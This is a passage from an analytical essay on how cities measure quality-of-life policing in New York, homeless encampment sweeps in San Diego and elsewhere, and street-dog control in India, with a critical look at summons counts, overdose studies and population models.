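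The police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, defended them without the broken windows argument, telling amNewYork that "this is not about preventing something worse" and that the aim was to improve daily life. This is a more honest claim than a promise to prevent murders, but the fall in shootings is no evidence for it. The city should instead show that residents' daily lives have improved, including those of the residents whom the teams police.

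The pilot's published measures provide little evidence of whether more order brought more safety. After 60 days, Mayor Eric Adams called the pilot a "resounding success" because the teams had answered more than 7,500 calls and issued over 6,100 summonses, according to NYC Mayor's Office (2025). Response times had also fallen by 16 minutes, which matters to someone stuck behind a blocked driveway. amNewYork reports that the encampment team had by then made 105 visits, cleaned 59 sites and placed one person in a shelter.

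In the city's management report, the NYPD says its goal is to reduce "the incidence of quality-of-life violations". Its critical measure for this goal is the number of summonses, which rose by 25%, from 70,124 in the first four months of one financial year to 87,768 in the same months of the next. A rise could mean that people broke more rules or that officers wrote more tickets. The department credits the Q-Teams, so it evidently attributes the rise to officers writing more tickets. The report sets no target for summonses. Elsewhere, it counts civilian complaints against officers and uses of force, both of which rose slightly, but it does not connect either with the teams.

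The weekly sheet, NYPD's *Citywide Quality of Life Stat* (2026), counts only calls. By late October 2026, calls to 311 for the year were 0.5% above the previous year's level, with noise calls down 6% and illegal-parking calls up 8%. This is a weak result after more than a year of citywide teams, but it doesn't prove that they failed, because people may call more when they expect an answer. In one Californian town in the Braga review, calls to the police rose under a neighbourhood policing programme, and the evaluator suspected that this was because residents had come to trust the officers.

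### Tickets that do not stand up

Counting summonses as a measure of success also gives officers credit for tickets that don't hold up. In the year to June 2026, NYPD officers wrote about 98,000 civil tickets for offences such as public urination and open containers of alcohol, and hearing officers threw out 47% of them (Feuerherd, 2026, *As NYPD cracked down on quality-of-life violations*). Most of these failed because of errors in the ticket or in how the officer delivered it. The department called these errors technicalities and said its officers had correctly identified unlawful behaviour. But its top lawyer told the city council, "We need to fix that" (Feuerherd, 2026, *NYPD lawyer says department needs to fix civil ticket process*).

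Electronic tickets are the obvious fix. The NYPD writes all its civil tickets by hand, while the city's buildings department issues most of its own electronically and has only 13% dismissed. Issuing tickets electronically would spare people hearings over illegible forms. More fines would also be upheld, but that wouldn't show whether fining someone for drinking beer on a step was sensible.

Criminal summonses are more serious because a person who neither pays nor contests one can face an arrest warrant. Judges dismissed about 65% of the cases they heard in 2024, and only 9% of that year's summonses ended in a conviction, but people still lost time and wages. Brooklyn's district attorney, Eric Gonzalez, who welcomed the new division when it launched, now says that people with outstanding warrants for small infractions may be less willing to help the police. If he is right, summonses for minor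 offences could make serious crimes harder to solve.

The summonses are concentrated in a few places. Feuerherd and Chen (2026), in *South Bronx, East New York lead NYC in littering and panhandling tickets*, report that officers in just one of the city's 78 precincts, in the South Bronx, wrote more than 60% of the criminal summonses for loitering in 2025 and the first half of 2026. Black and Hispanic people received nearly 82% of all criminal summonses in the first half of 2026. The NYPD says its officers are responding to 311 calls, which have risen by 215% in that precinct since 2015, and that summonses there are down 20% this year. Michael Rempel, one of the researchers behind the figures, responds that loitering and open containers are not offences that officers typically handle after 311 complaints, so writing so many of these summonses is a choice.

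Residents also disagree with each other. Das Angshu, a plumber in East New York, is glad to see the police and thinks they are doing a public service. Malaika Holder, a lifelong Bronx resident, points out that much of the social life there is hanging about outdoors. "A lot of our third spaces are stoops," she says. Using a camera to count people on steps would not show whether they were causing a nuisance or having a party.

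### Decide what the system may do about each problem

New York has narrowed some of these rules without giving up its goals. In March 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani ended criminal summonses for minor traffic offences by cyclists, but the NYPD told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that it would keep enforcing traffic safety by other means. In November the NYPD told officers to stop ticketing people for spitting, except on public transport, and drivers for leaving engines idling, except after a specific complaint (Feuerherd, 2026, *NYPD curbs spitting and idling tickets amid complaints about quality-of-life crackdown*). The November change is small, since those two offences accounted for 771 civil tickets in the previous financial year, less than 1% of the total.

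Software needs the same kind of rule, because an objective that counts only crime can favour the harsher method even when it prevents less crime at each place. Suppose that street corners have 100 crimes a year each, and that a city can afford problem-solving at 10 corners or aggressive enforcement at 40. By the review's averages, problem-solving would prevent 25 crimes at each corner, or 250 in all. Aggressive enforcement would prevent only 9 at each, but 360 in all, so the software would choose it, even though the evidence for aggressive enforcement at 40 corners is compatible with anything from 920 fewer crimes to 320 more.

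Suppose the aggressive plan also requires 40,000 stops. It prevents 110 more crimes than problem-solving, or one for about every 360 stops. If the city thinks 360 stops do more harm than one average crime, problem-solving is the better plan. A designer can include that judgement in the objective by giving each stop a weight, or can remove stops for minor offences from the permitted actions. The second option is easier to check and does not require anyone to decide exactly how much harm a stop does.

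The designer also has to record what officers did at each place and what happened to the people there. New York's weekly sheet has no column for either, so two precincts could report the same fall in noise calls even if one had talked to a bar owner about the speakers and the other had ticketed everybody on the pavement outside.

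## Count what happens to people who are moved on

When a crew clears a camp, the city can close the complaint, but the people who lived there still need somewhere to sleep that night. San Diego, California, is a good place to study what sweeps achieve because a newspaper and the city's auditor both examined its figures in spring 2026.

### A sweep in San Diego, step by step

A sweep in San Diego starts when someone reports a camp on the city's app, Get It Done, or when officials know that a camp tends to come back. The San Diego Union-Tribune followed what happens next in an analysis that the Miami Herald also ran, as *What happens after a homeless encampment sweep*. Workers post a notice giving people 24 hours to leave. On the day of the sweep, police officers tell anyone still there to move, and a contractor's crew shovels what remains into bins and empties them into a garbage truck. Another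 crew then sprays the pavement with disinfectant.

Crews set aside things that would be hard to replace or whose owners they can identify. They have recovered medicines, identity cards and a wheelchair, but most of what they store goes unclaimed. Franklin Coopersmith, a deputy director of the city department responsible, says that people often leave behind things they no longer want. Manolo Di Pradonelli, a Marine veteran who has been homeless for ten years, says he has lost his tent, money, clothes and his grandfather's jewellery in sweeps. The San Diego Office of the City Auditor's *Performance Audit of the City's Response to Homeless Encampments* (2026) found that the storage rules generally follow best practice, but recommended offering impound notices in Spanish too.

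Most people don't go far. At one sweep in April 2026, residents dragged their tents across the street, where about two dozen others were camping on a private lot that the city's ban doesn't cover. Valeria Burton, 66, crosses the street when crews come because her feet are too swollen for her to walk any farther. Crews cleared the corner of K and 16th streets at least 107 times in 2025.

Outreach workers stay away from sweeps so that people don't associate them with enforcement. Some want more warning. Tyler Renner of the charity PATH says at least 72 hours' notice, and ideally a week, gives his colleagues time to connect people with shelter. But a city that measures its response times has a reason to hurry. San Diego's environmental department cut its average response to a camp report from 47 days to 17 in one year. That helped residents who had waited weeks for an answer, but under that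 measure any extra day spent finding someone a bed counts as a delay.

### What the law allows

Since the ruling in Grants Pass v. Johnson, US cities may fine, ticket or arrest people for living outside even when there are too few shelter beds (The Colorado Sun, 2024). A month later, California's governor ordered state agencies to adopt policies on camps and encouraged cities to do the same. *Clearing homeless encampments may reduce public disorder*, from the think tank R Street Institute, says President Trump's July 2025 executive order rewards communities for making it a crime to sleep outdoors and increases involuntary commitment, which means confining people for treatment without their consent.

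Monthly camp closures in Oakland, California, rose from 14.4 before the Grants Pass ruling to 32.2 after it, according to Oakland Voices' *Oakland homelessness encampment closures doubled within last two years*. Santa Clara University's *Homeless Encampment Closures Before and After City of Grants Pass v Johnson* reports that closures also spread into lower-income areas.

The protections people have when they are moved on still depend on local rules. In April 2026 an Oakland council member proposed a policy that keeps seven days' notice for ordinary closures but allows shorter notice, or none, for urgent hazards (Houston, 2026, *Repeal 2020 Encampment Management Policy and Adopt 2025 Encampment Abatement Policy*). It also defines "encampment" to exclude vehicles, and lets the city tow vehicles that people live in. Under a rule like that, whether software labels a shelter as a tent or a van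 would also affect which protections its owner gets.

San Diego's ordinance, which the mayor signed in June 2023, bans overnight camping on public property when a shelter bed is available. Police captain Stephen Shebloski acknowledges that when there is no bed, officers can tell people where they can't camp but have no clear answer about where they should go.

### Complaints fell much faster than homelessness

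San Diego received 66,000 new reports of camps in 2023 and 40,000 in 2025. That would be an excellent result if the goal were to reduce complaints, but the auditor's count of people, taken on one night each January, does not show the same improvement.

| San Diego | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reports of camps | 66,000 | 40,000 | −39% |
| People living in public spaces | 3,028 | 2,510 | −17% |
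| People in the city's safe sleeping and parking sites | 257 | 844 | +228% |
| All people without shelter | 3,285 | 3,354 | +2% |

People can legally stay in a tent or a vehicle at the safe sites, which the city runs, but the federal definition still counts them as unsheltered. Some people were better off, since 587 more had somewhere to stay without a crew turning up. But the number of unsheltered people did not fall, and anyone who looked only at complaints would think the city had solved more than a third of the problem.

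Even the fall in complaints depends on the starting year. The auditor found that reports averaged 13% more in the two financial years after the ordinance than in the two before it. Both results can be right if reports peaked around the time the ban began. For example, if a city gets 30,000, 50,000, 50,000 and 40,000 reports in four successive years, reports fall by a fifth in the last year, but the last two years still average 12.5% more than the first two.

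Between January 2023 and January 2024, the number of people living in public spaces downtown fell from 1,939 to 1,019. Over the same year, the auditor's estimate for the rest of the city rose from 1,089 to 1,713, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the downtown fall. A system that covered only downtown would have recorded the fall and missed the increase elsewhere. The counts don't identify individuals, so the auditor could not trace who went where.

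San Diego spent more than $7 million on sweeps in the 2025 financial year, not including the cost of the police officers who supervise them. Arrests for camping offences rose from 196 to 391 in two years. Officers and outreach workers also made more than twice as many referrals to shelter as a few years earlier, but only one referral in nine led to a place. The shelters and safe sleeping sites were 95% full.

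The City of San Diego's *Street homelessness down two years in a row* (2026) quotes Mayor Todd Gloria, who credits more shelter, services and housing for the fall, and he may well be right. The State of California's *San Diego County* reports that one state grant programme housed 5,684 people in the San Diego area between January 2023 and June 2025. Homelessness also fell across the state in 2025, so neither the sweeps nor the ordinance can explain the whole change in San Diego.

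Counting tents would be an even weaker measure than counting complaints, because the count falls when a crew takes someone's tent, even if that person is still homeless and now sleeps under a blanket. *Health risk associated with residential relocation among people who inject drugs* (Chiang, Bluthenthal and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 351 homeless people in San Francisco, in which 46% said city officials had confiscated their belongings. A sharp fall in the tent count is therefore good news only if the city can say where the people went.

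### Do sweeps lead people indoors?

*Forced Displacement of People Experiencing Homelessness* (Morande, Serry and colleagues, 2026) used street outreach workers' records to follow people after clearances. Most stayed nearby and were unlikely to move indoors, and they were at high risk of losing touch with the workers who might have found them housing. Camps became smaller, which may make homelessness less visible. A camera would therefore detect less disorder even though the same people were still sleeping outside, in places where outreach workers were less likely to find them.

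*Encampment sweeps and persistent homelessness*, the Vancouver study, examined whether sweeps keep people homeless. About every six months, its researchers interviewed 235 homeless people who use drugs, 128 of whom left homelessness during the study. Compared with other participants, people whose belongings officials had confiscated left homelessness at about a third of the rate, and people whom officials had forced to move left at only 7% of the rate.

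These differences are probably too large, because at each interview the Vancouver researchers asked about housing and sweeps over the same six months. Someone who had spent those months in a room had no tent for the city to take, so finding a room would itself have prevented a sweep. When the researchers instead compared people by whether officials had moved them in the six months before that period, those who had been moved left homelessness at half the rate of the others, but the 95% interval ran from 14% to 170% of the others' rate. Sweeps may well delay the move indoors, but this study can't establish that they do. Not every move indoors was a lasting improvement either, since 70% of those who left homelessness went to single rooms in hotels, many of which are in poor condition.

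### A simulation of deaths over ten years

*Population-Level Health Effects of Involuntary Displacement of People Experiencing Unsheltered Homelessness* (Barocas, Nall and colleagues, 2023) gives a widely reported estimate of the harm to health. It uses a computer model of homeless people in 23 US cities who inject drugs or used to. Each simulated person has an age, a sex, a history of drug use, and some chance each week of overdosing, getting a serious infection, going into hospital, starting treatment or dying. The researchers simulated ten years in each city twice, first with nobody forced to move and then with everyone at constant risk of displacement.

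Being forced to move changes three probabilities in the model:

- The chance of an overdose is multiplied by 2.50.
- The chance of starting to share used syringes is multiplied by 2.26.
- The chance of starting medication for opioid addiction is multiplied by 0.62.

With continual displacement, the model produced between 974 and 2,175 more overdose deaths per 10,000 people, depending on the city. Displacement accounted for between 15.6% and 24.4% of all deaths over the ten years, a share that Barocas and colleagues calculate as

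share = 100 − 100 × (deaths without displacement ÷ deaths with it)

If 100 people would have died anyway and 125 die with displacement, displacement accounts for 20% of the deaths but increases them by 25%. These two percentages are easy to confuse. The Marshall Project (2025) describes the result as up to a 25% increase in deaths, but by the same calculation, a share of 24.4% means about 32% more deaths.

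The result depends mainly on the three multipliers. Barocas and colleagues report that overdose deaths rose by 71% to 94%, but they divided each increase by the average of the two scenarios. Compared in the usual way with the figure without displacement, overdose deaths were 2.1 to 2.8 times as high. That is close to the multiplier of 2.50 that the researchers put in, so the model mostly calculates what would follow if that number were right and applied every week for ten years.

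All three multipliers come from Chiang and colleagues, who interviewed 601 people who inject drugs in Los Angeles and San Francisco. They asked how many times people had slept in a different place in the last 30 days, whatever the reason, and 72% had done so at least once. Barocas and colleagues describe those with the higher risk as forcibly displaced, but some had probably chosen to leave somewhere dangerous. The interviewers also asked about overdoses over six months, so an overdose could have come before the move, or even led to it.

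A later survey asked directly about forced displacement and still found a strong link to overdose. *Housing and displacement as risk factors for negative health outcomes* covers 472 people in Los Angeles and Denver who inject drugs. It reports that homeless people whom the authorities had displaced had 3.84 times the comparison group's risk of non-fatal overdose. Among the displaced, 69% had lost syringes, 56% had lost naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, and 22% had lost their addiction medicine. Those losses are a plausible reason for the higher risk.

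The simulation also assumes that everyone remains homeless for ten years and that the threat of displacement is constant. Barocas and colleagues accept that this may exaggerate the harm. Some city officials objected that the model assumes nobody is offered housing or services. The researchers varied the inputs and found no feasible scenario in which displacement benefited people. However, they kept the overdose multiplier at 1 or above, so they did not test whether a sweep could make an overdose less likely.

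The model is not suited to forecasting deaths in a particular city. Barocas and colleagues call their estimates "a broad guide rather than … a predictive tool", and the intervals are very wide. The lowest city estimate without displacement was 795 overdose deaths per 10,000 people, with a 99% interval from 0 to 4,198. The lowest with displacement was 1,851, with an interval from 1,163 to 7,958. In HealthDay's *Forcibly displacing homeless people leads to spikes in deaths, overdoses and hospitalizations*, Barocas says such models give a sense of whether policy is heading in the right or wrong direction.

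The percentages also can't be applied to all homeless people, because the model includes only people who have injected drugs. *Involuntary displacement and self-reported health in a cross-sectional survey* covers a broader group, 397 homeless people in Denver. Those who had been displaced had about twice the odds of reporting an infectious disease or worsening mental health, but there was no clear difference in injuries or chronic illness. Researchers questioned each person only once, so the results can't rule out that poor health made some people more likely to be moved on.

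### Overdoses after sweeps in Minneapolis

A new study from Minneapolis comes closer to measuring the effect of clearing a camp. Kumi Smith, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, worked with people who had been homeless to record 87 clearances between April 2024 and March 2025. Her team compared the dates and places with 1,431 emergency calls about non-fatal overdoses. In the three days after a clearance, the risk of an overdose within two to four blocks was 65% higher than expected, according to Stokes (2026), in *Study*. The increase was still statistically significant when the team looked at eight blocks and two weeks.

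The short interval makes this evidence more persuasive than a survey, because little else in a neighbourhood changes in three days. It still relies on emergency calls. If people who lose their tents take drugs in the open, passers-by may report overdoses that friends in the camp would have treated with naloxone. Some of the increase would then come from more reporting rather than more overdoses. A city could check by comparing the calls with hospital and ambulance records.

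Keith Humphreys, a Stanford professor who supports needle exchanges, objects that the study leaves out the harms that sweeps address, such as residents' safety fears, lost trade and parks that people can't use. "People who use drugs matter. So does everybody else," he told Stokes. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the overdose figure to settle the whole question, but it doesn't make the figure wrong. A city's count of complaints, in turn, leaves out what happens to the people who are moved on.

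### Does crime fall after a sweep?

Neighbours who ask for a sweep often complain about theft, drugs and assaults. Pranav Padmanabhan and colleagues, including Barocas, examined 300 sweeps in Denver between November 2019 and July 2023 and about 265,000 reported crimes. They drew rings around each camp, out to three-quarters of a mile, and compared crime in the weeks before and after the sweep with the level they would otherwise have expected.

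Within a quarter of a mile of the cleared camps, crime fell by 9% in the first week, or about one of the 10 to 15 crimes reported there each week. After three weeks the reduction had shrunk to 3.9%. The Colorado Sun reports that total crime further out did not change on average. About half of the reduction near the camps came from fewer car thefts and less public disorder, but the R Street Institute notes that crimes against people increased, mainly minor assaults between a quarter and half a mile away. This may be because sweeps break up groups who know each other, which earlier interviews with homeless people suggest leads to more violence among them.

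The university's press release claims more than these results support. Pieters (2024), in *Involuntary Sweeps of Homeless Encampments Do Not Improve Public Safety, Study Finds*, calls the decrease insignificant, although it was small but statistically significant. The release also concludes that camps cannot be linked to a rise in crime, which the study did not test. If a camp moves three streets away, any crime connected with it may move too, and total crime would then stay the same whether or not the camp had been causing it.

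The study was also too short to show whether closing a camp for good makes an area safer, and it left out sexual assault because police withhold the locations to protect victims. But it does show that a city should not expect a routine sweep to reduce crime much.

### The case for clearing camps

The strongest reasons for clearing a camp often concern the people inside it. In 2017 an outbreak of hepatitis A in San Diego killed 20 people, most of them homeless, and made hundreds more ill. In 2021 shigellosis, which also spreads through poor sanitation, infected 53 people there, all of them homeless. Coopersmith says that if his crews stayed away from some blocks for days, people would be living among faeces and needles.

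Fire and violence are serious dangers too. Fires in camps fell by 39% along a stretch of San Diego freeways where the city recently took on the job of clearing camps, according to Voice of San Diego. The murder rate in Skid Row, an area of Los Angeles with many camps, is 17 times that of the city as a whole. LAist's *Skid Row's murder rate is 17 times higher than LA overall* (2026) reports that fatal shootings of homeless people cluster around the camps, and that experts disagree about how to reduce the shootings.

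In Minneapolis, the police chief, Brian O'Hara, linked 15 fatal shootings in one year to violence around camps and said that fewer camps had meant fewer shootings. Reporters obtained the police reports and found that attackers had shot several camp residents in their tents or in public. But other cases, such as a botched drug sale in a charity shop's car park, seemed to be on the list only because they happened nearby (Star Tribune, *Minneapolis encampments are largely gone*). The chief's figure therefore overstated how much of the violence came from the camps.

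Some of these benefits are possible without making people leave. Officials found after the hepatitis outbreak that better sanitation could have slowed it, and a city can provide toilets, bins and regular cleaning without moving the camp. The disabled people who sued Portland needed a clear pavement, which a crew can sometimes provide by moving a tent a few feet. Fire and violence are harder to prevent without moving people. A very crowded camp may be dangerous even if it is clean, and in an emergency nobody should have to wait a week for an outreach worker.

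Relying on complaint counts can lead a city to give up too soon on alternatives to sweeps. Last year San Diego suspended sweeps on one street for a week so that teams could do intensive outreach. Coopersmith says he has never seen the area so damaged or received so many complaints. The neighbours had good reason to complain, but a system trained on complaints would rate the outreach a failure even if the teams had found a room for everyone who wanted one.

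Oakland offers some evidence for the other side. While the city was closing more camps, its unsheltered population fell about 26%, from 3,659 in 2024 to 2,695 in 2026, according to counts in the City of Oakland's *Oakland Homelessness Falls Nearly 20 Percent* (2026). The closures might have pushed some people to accept shelter, which Humphreys thinks can happen. They might also have made people harder to count, or had nothing to do with the fall. Oakland at least shows that more closures don't always come with more homelessness.

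### Clearances that offer somewhere to go

Some cities try to find people a place to stay before they close a camp. In theory this serves everybody, since neighbours get the pavement back and people from the camp get a room. The results so far have depended on what the city can offer.

An audit by New York's comptroller, which the Vancouver study cites, looked at a programme that did little to house people. Howard University's *Encampment Living in New York City* adds that people had returned to nearly a third of the 99 cleared sites the auditors examined. Minneapolis made more offers of shelter, and the city's *Encampment closures data* reports that staff offered it to everyone affected by closures in the first half of 2026.

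| Place | What the city did | What happened to people |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2022 | Cleared camps and referred people to shelter | Of 2,308 people, 90 stayed in a shelter for more than a day and 3 got permanent housing |
| Vancouver, 2023–25 | Moved people on, almost always without an offer of housing | In 121 reports of displacement there were 2 offers, and 1 person moved in |
| Minneapolis, January–June 2026 | Visited repeatedly and offered everyone shelter | Of about 290 people affected, 18 accepted |
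| San Diego freeways | Gave 48 hours' notice and sent outreach workers | 44 people joined a safe sleeping programme and staff connected 13 with housing |
| San Diego River, 2024 | Spent four months on casework before the clean-up | 48 people moved to shelters or city-run sites and 8 to longer-term housing |

The New York figures are uncertain because the city tracked its referrals poorly. Minneapolis offered everyone shelter, but only about 6% accepted. Claire Herbert, a sociologist at the University of Oregon, says people refuse because what the city offers indoors doesn't meet their needs. She says they are more likely to accept when outreach starts early and shelter is available at once, especially if it isn't a shared dormitory. Renner also reports much higher acceptance when a city sets beds aside for a particular camp. If they are right, recording only that someone "refused shelter"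 would leave out the reason. Officials might conclude that people preferred the street, and the city would go on making an offer that few want.

The river project helped more people into housing than most sweeps do, but it was expensive. A $3.6 million state grant paid for it, or about $64,000 for each of the 56 people who moved, if the whole grant went on this work. Most of them still had no home of their own. Four months of casework can't create flats, and where there are none, a safe place to sleep may be the best a city can offer.

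Managed camps need not bring more crime. The Colorado Sun found that in 2021, the first full year of Denver's camps, reported crime fell by 2.8% in the six neighbourhoods that hosted them and rose by 14.3% across the city. The neighbourhoods might have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the camps reduced crime, but it is some reassurance for residents who expect camps to increase it.

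To compare these approaches, a city needs to know how many people were at each site before staff arrived, what the staff offered them, and where they were sleeping a month and six months later. When the Union-Tribune asked San Diego officials whether they tracked what people in camps needed and whether sweeps helped them into housing, the officials gave few details. Outreach workers can collect this information better than cleaning crews can, if people can trust them not to pass it to the police.

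## Count what animal control does to animals and to people

Street dogs can threaten human life more directly than tents do, because they bite and some carry rabies. Rabies kills about 60,000 people a year, mostly in low- and middle-income countries, according to *Managing free-roaming domestic dog populations using surgical sterilisation* (Fielding, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025). Bites and rabies mainly affect poorer people, and death rates are high in rural areas, where treatment is harder to get.

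*In Re* (Mehta, 2026), the Indian Supreme Court's May judgment on street dogs, cites press reports of about 263,000 bites and 17 deaths in the state of Tamil Nadu in the first four months of 2026. That is 26% more bites a month than in 2025. Karnataka had more than 200,000 bites and at least 25 rabies deaths in the same four months. Part of the increase could come from more victims going to a clinic, which would save lives, and the figures for Bengaluru include bites by pet dogs. Bite counts are also a poor guide to deaths, which depend on whether the dog has rabies and whether the victim is treated in time.

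Many of the people in the worst cases are old or very young. Choudhury, in *Retired HC judge paralysed after stray dog attack, 20 attacked in Surat*, reports on a Supreme Court hearing in December 2026. The judges discussed a 73-year-old woman in Indore who lost part of her nose to a pack of dogs, and 20 people in Surat, including a child of about ten, who were bitten within 24 hours. People who are never bitten may still change where they walk or work for fear of it.

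### Kill, shelter, or sterilise and return

Killing dogs or taking them to shelters immediately lowers the number on the street. Sterilising dogs and returning them prevents births, so the number falls later, and only if dogs die or leave faster than young dogs and newcomers replace them.

The usual objection to removal is that other dogs move in. Suppose a district has food for 100 street dogs, and 70 of its 100 dogs are vaccinated against rabies. A crew takes away 40 at random, leaving 60, of which 42 are vaccinated. If 40 unvaccinated dogs then arrive or grow up there, the district has 100 dogs again, but only 42 are protected. If the crew had instead sterilised, vaccinated and returned the same 40 dogs, 82 would be protected.

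How many new dogs arrive after a removal depends on the place. A school with a wall, a gate and covered bins may stay free of dogs, while a market with open rubbish probably will not. So a city could be right to remove dogs from some places but wrong to remove them everywhere.

Fielding and colleagues report that killing often leaves a younger population that moves about more and catches disease more easily, although their evidence comes from badgers. Killing has also failed to control rabies in many places, and the World Organisation for Animal Health does not consider it an effective or sustainable way to manage street dogs. Sheltering spares the dogs' lives, but the city then has to feed and house each dog until it dies or somebody adopts it.

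### A randomised trial in Goa

The best evidence on sterilise-and-return comes from Goa, a small, relatively affluent Indian state. Fielding and colleagues grouped ten sites into five matched pairs and randomly chose one site in each pair for the programme. Crews caught 3,222 dogs, sterilised them at field clinics, notched their ears and returned them. This took about four months at each site and raised the share of adult females sterilised to between 58% and 66%.

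Surveyors rode fixed routes on motorised two-wheelers at all ten sites and counted the dogs they saw. The surveys ran from May 2020 to January 2023, 26 months after the first operations. The researchers did not tell the surveyors which sites had the programme, though the surveyors could probably tell from the number of notched ears.

| Change in what surveyors saw | Sites with the programme | Control sites |
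|---|---|---|
| Adult dogs | −10% | −12% |
| Puppies | −40% | −17% |
| Share of adult females that were nursing | −26% | +1% |
| Unsterilised males, after the operations | +13% | −7% |
| Unsterilised females, after the operations | +5% | −9% |

The programme reduced births but made no detectable difference to the number of adult dogs. The 95% interval runs from 7% fewer adults than in the control sites to 11% more, so a large reduction within that period is unlikely.

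One possible reason is that few puppies survive to adulthood anyway. If 100 puppies compete for ten places, cutting their number to 60 may still leave all ten places filled. Fielding and colleagues also think unsterilised dogs moved in from outside, perhaps because sterilised dogs defend their territory less. If so, newcomers can be a problem for sterilise-and-return as well as removal.

A bigger or longer programme might do better. Each of the five sites with the programme was only 8.5 to 25 square kilometres and had a single campaign. Coverage also stayed below 80%, the level at which Humane World for Animals says complaints fell in Vadodara and Lucknow. Fielding and colleagues suggest working across larger connected areas for longer, so that fewer dogs can wander in.

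### Healthier dogs and more frightened residents

The Goa trial also recorded the dogs' condition, which most counts of street dogs leave out. Surveyors judged 88% of the dogs they saw to be an ideal weight. The share of underweight adults fell from 8.5% to 2.8% at the programme sites and from 9.1% to 3.6% at the control sites. Most of this improvement probably came from food returning to the streets after India's first Covid lockdown, and sterilisation made at most a small difference.

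In the first year, the share of nursing mothers that were underweight was 24 percentage points higher than the share of other females. Fewer litters therefore probably meant less hunger for females, and fewer puppies died young. But every sterilised dog was captured and operated on. Goa's dogs are also unusually healthy. Surveys in northern Indian cities have found 70% or more of dogs underweight, so the effects could be different there.

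The researchers questioned 334 households before the programme and again about a year after it. Residents of the programme sites were more likely than people at the control sites to say there were fewer dogs and less barking. But they were no less likely to call stray dogs a problem, and they became more likely to say they were often or always afraid of them. Fielding and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have drawn attention to the dogs, although only 27% of residents at the programme sites had noticed the campaign.

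A city could have called this programme a success if it measured noise complaints or a failure if it measured fear, with the same number of adult dogs in the streets. Neither measure would show whether the dogs bit fewer people, and the trial did not count bites. An earlier randomised trial found that sterilising male street dogs did not make them less aggressive.

### Studies with and without control sites

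Earlier studies often reported that sterilisation reduced dog numbers, but most had nothing to compare the result with. Fielding and colleagues summarise them:

| Place | Result | Comparable control area? |
|---|---|---|
| Jaipur, India | 28% fewer dogs over 5 years | No |
| Jodhpur, India, six areas | 3% to 51% fewer over 2 years | No |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 25% fewer over 5 years | No |
| Ukraine | More dogs over 15 months, with 17% to 52% sterilised | No |
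| Brazil | No change over 14 months, with over 80% sterilised | Yes, but each group had fewer than 100 dogs |
| Goa, India | No difference in adult numbers | Yes, at random |

In Goa, adult numbers fell by 10% at the sites with the sterilisation programme, but the control sites showed that they would probably have fallen anyway. Without that comparison, the researchers might have credited sterilisation. The reductions in Jaipur and Bangkok were larger and took five years, so they may be real, but without a control area nobody can tell how much of them the programmes caused.

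The same doubt applies to bites. Lawyers for animal welfare groups told the Supreme Court that bites in Dehradun had fallen by more than 68% under a well-run sterilisation programme. That would be a large benefit to residents if the programme caused it. A city could test this by starting a programme in some districts before others and comparing hospital records.

### Scoring dogs' welfare in a model

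A planner comparing these methods needs to know how the dogs live as well as how many there are. *Assessing the impact of free-roaming dog population management through systems modelling* (Smith, Quinnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer model that tracks dog numbers, staff costs and welfare together. The model is based on Lviv, a Ukrainian city with an estimated 20,000 dogs on its streets, 3,750 in shelters and about 100,000 in homes.

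Without a programme, the number of street dogs, S, changes each month by

dS/dt = r × S × (1 − S/K) + α × O − δ × S

Here r is the growth rate when there is plenty of room (0.03), K is the number of dogs the streets can support (20,000), and O is the number of owned dogs. Owners abandon or let loose a share α of their dogs each month (0.003), and people adopt a share δ of the street dogs (0.007). Killing or sheltering removes a further share of S. Sterilising moves dogs into a separate group that cannot breed but still takes up room.

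With 100,000 owned dogs, about 300 a month (α × O) move from homes to the streets. A city that manages only street dogs will keep getting new ones this way.

Smith and colleagues measure welfare with scores from 1 to 5 that 60 Italian vets gave in an earlier study. The vets judged dogs' freedom from hunger, discomfort, pain and fear, and their chance to behave normally. Owned dogs scored 3.5, neutered street dogs 3.1, shelter dogs 2.8 and unneutered street dogs 2.3. Taking an unneutered street dog to a shelter therefore raises its score by 0.5, while neutering it and returning it to the street raises its score by 0.8. The scores are the opinions of vets in one country, and the right score for a crowded Indian shelter might be much lower.

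Smith and colleagues then average the scores over the dog population, which can make killing look humane. For example, five owned dogs and five unneutered street dogs have an average score of 2.9. Neutering the street dogs raises the average to 3.3, but killing them raises it to 3.5, because the lowest-scoring dogs are no longer counted. Anyone who uses such an average to plan animal control should report deaths separately.

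### The best method depends on how long the city waits

Smith and colleagues define high coverage as killing, sheltering or neutering 70% of street dogs a year. At that rate, killing removes almost 1,400 dogs in the first month and neutering removes none. The order changes if the city keeps its programme going until the numbers settle. Solving the model's equations with the published values gives these approximate results:

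| Programme at high coverage | Dogs on the street | Dogs in shelters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23,700 | 2,100 |
| Responsible ownership alone | 16,600 | 1,300 |
| Neutering alone | At most 15,700 | 2,100 |
| Sheltering | 6,700 | 13,900 |
| Killing | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| Neutering and responsible ownership | At most 2,400 | 1,300 |

(The two neutering figures are upper limits because they use the lowest death rate that the model allows for neutered dogs.)

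Killing leaves fewer dogs on the street than neutering alone, but the city would have to kill about 4,500 dogs a year indefinitely to keep the street population at 6,400. If it stopped after five years, the population would pass 20,000 again about four years later. Neutering works best when combined with responsible ownership, meaning that fewer owners abandon their dogs and more people adopt from shelters. Smith and colleagues conclude that this combination has the greatest potential over longer periods, is cost-effective and improves welfare.

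Sheltering reduces the number of dogs on the street by 72%, but most of those dogs are still alive and the city has to care for them. The model allows for either 13 or 120 shelter dogs per kennel worker, so 13,900 dogs would need about 1,070 workers or about 116. At the model's pay rates, after about six days with 13 dogs per worker, or 60 days with 120, housing a dog costs more in wages than neutering it. Housing costs less with 120 dogs per worker because each dog gets much less attention.

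The model is better for comparing methods than for forecasting a city's dog population. High coverage for responsible ownership means cutting abandonment by 90%, which would be remarkable for any campaign. The growth rate r also combines births, deaths and migration, so the model cannot represent new dogs moving in because neutered dogs no longer chase them away, as may have happened in Goa.

### India's Supreme Court changes course

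India's Supreme Court had to choose between these methods for the whole country. It opened the case itself, under the title "City Hounded by Strays, Kids Pay Price". In August 2025 it ordered the capture of the Delhi region's street dogs. Eleven days later it accepted that the authorities might be unable to carry out the order, and allowed crews to return dogs to their streets.

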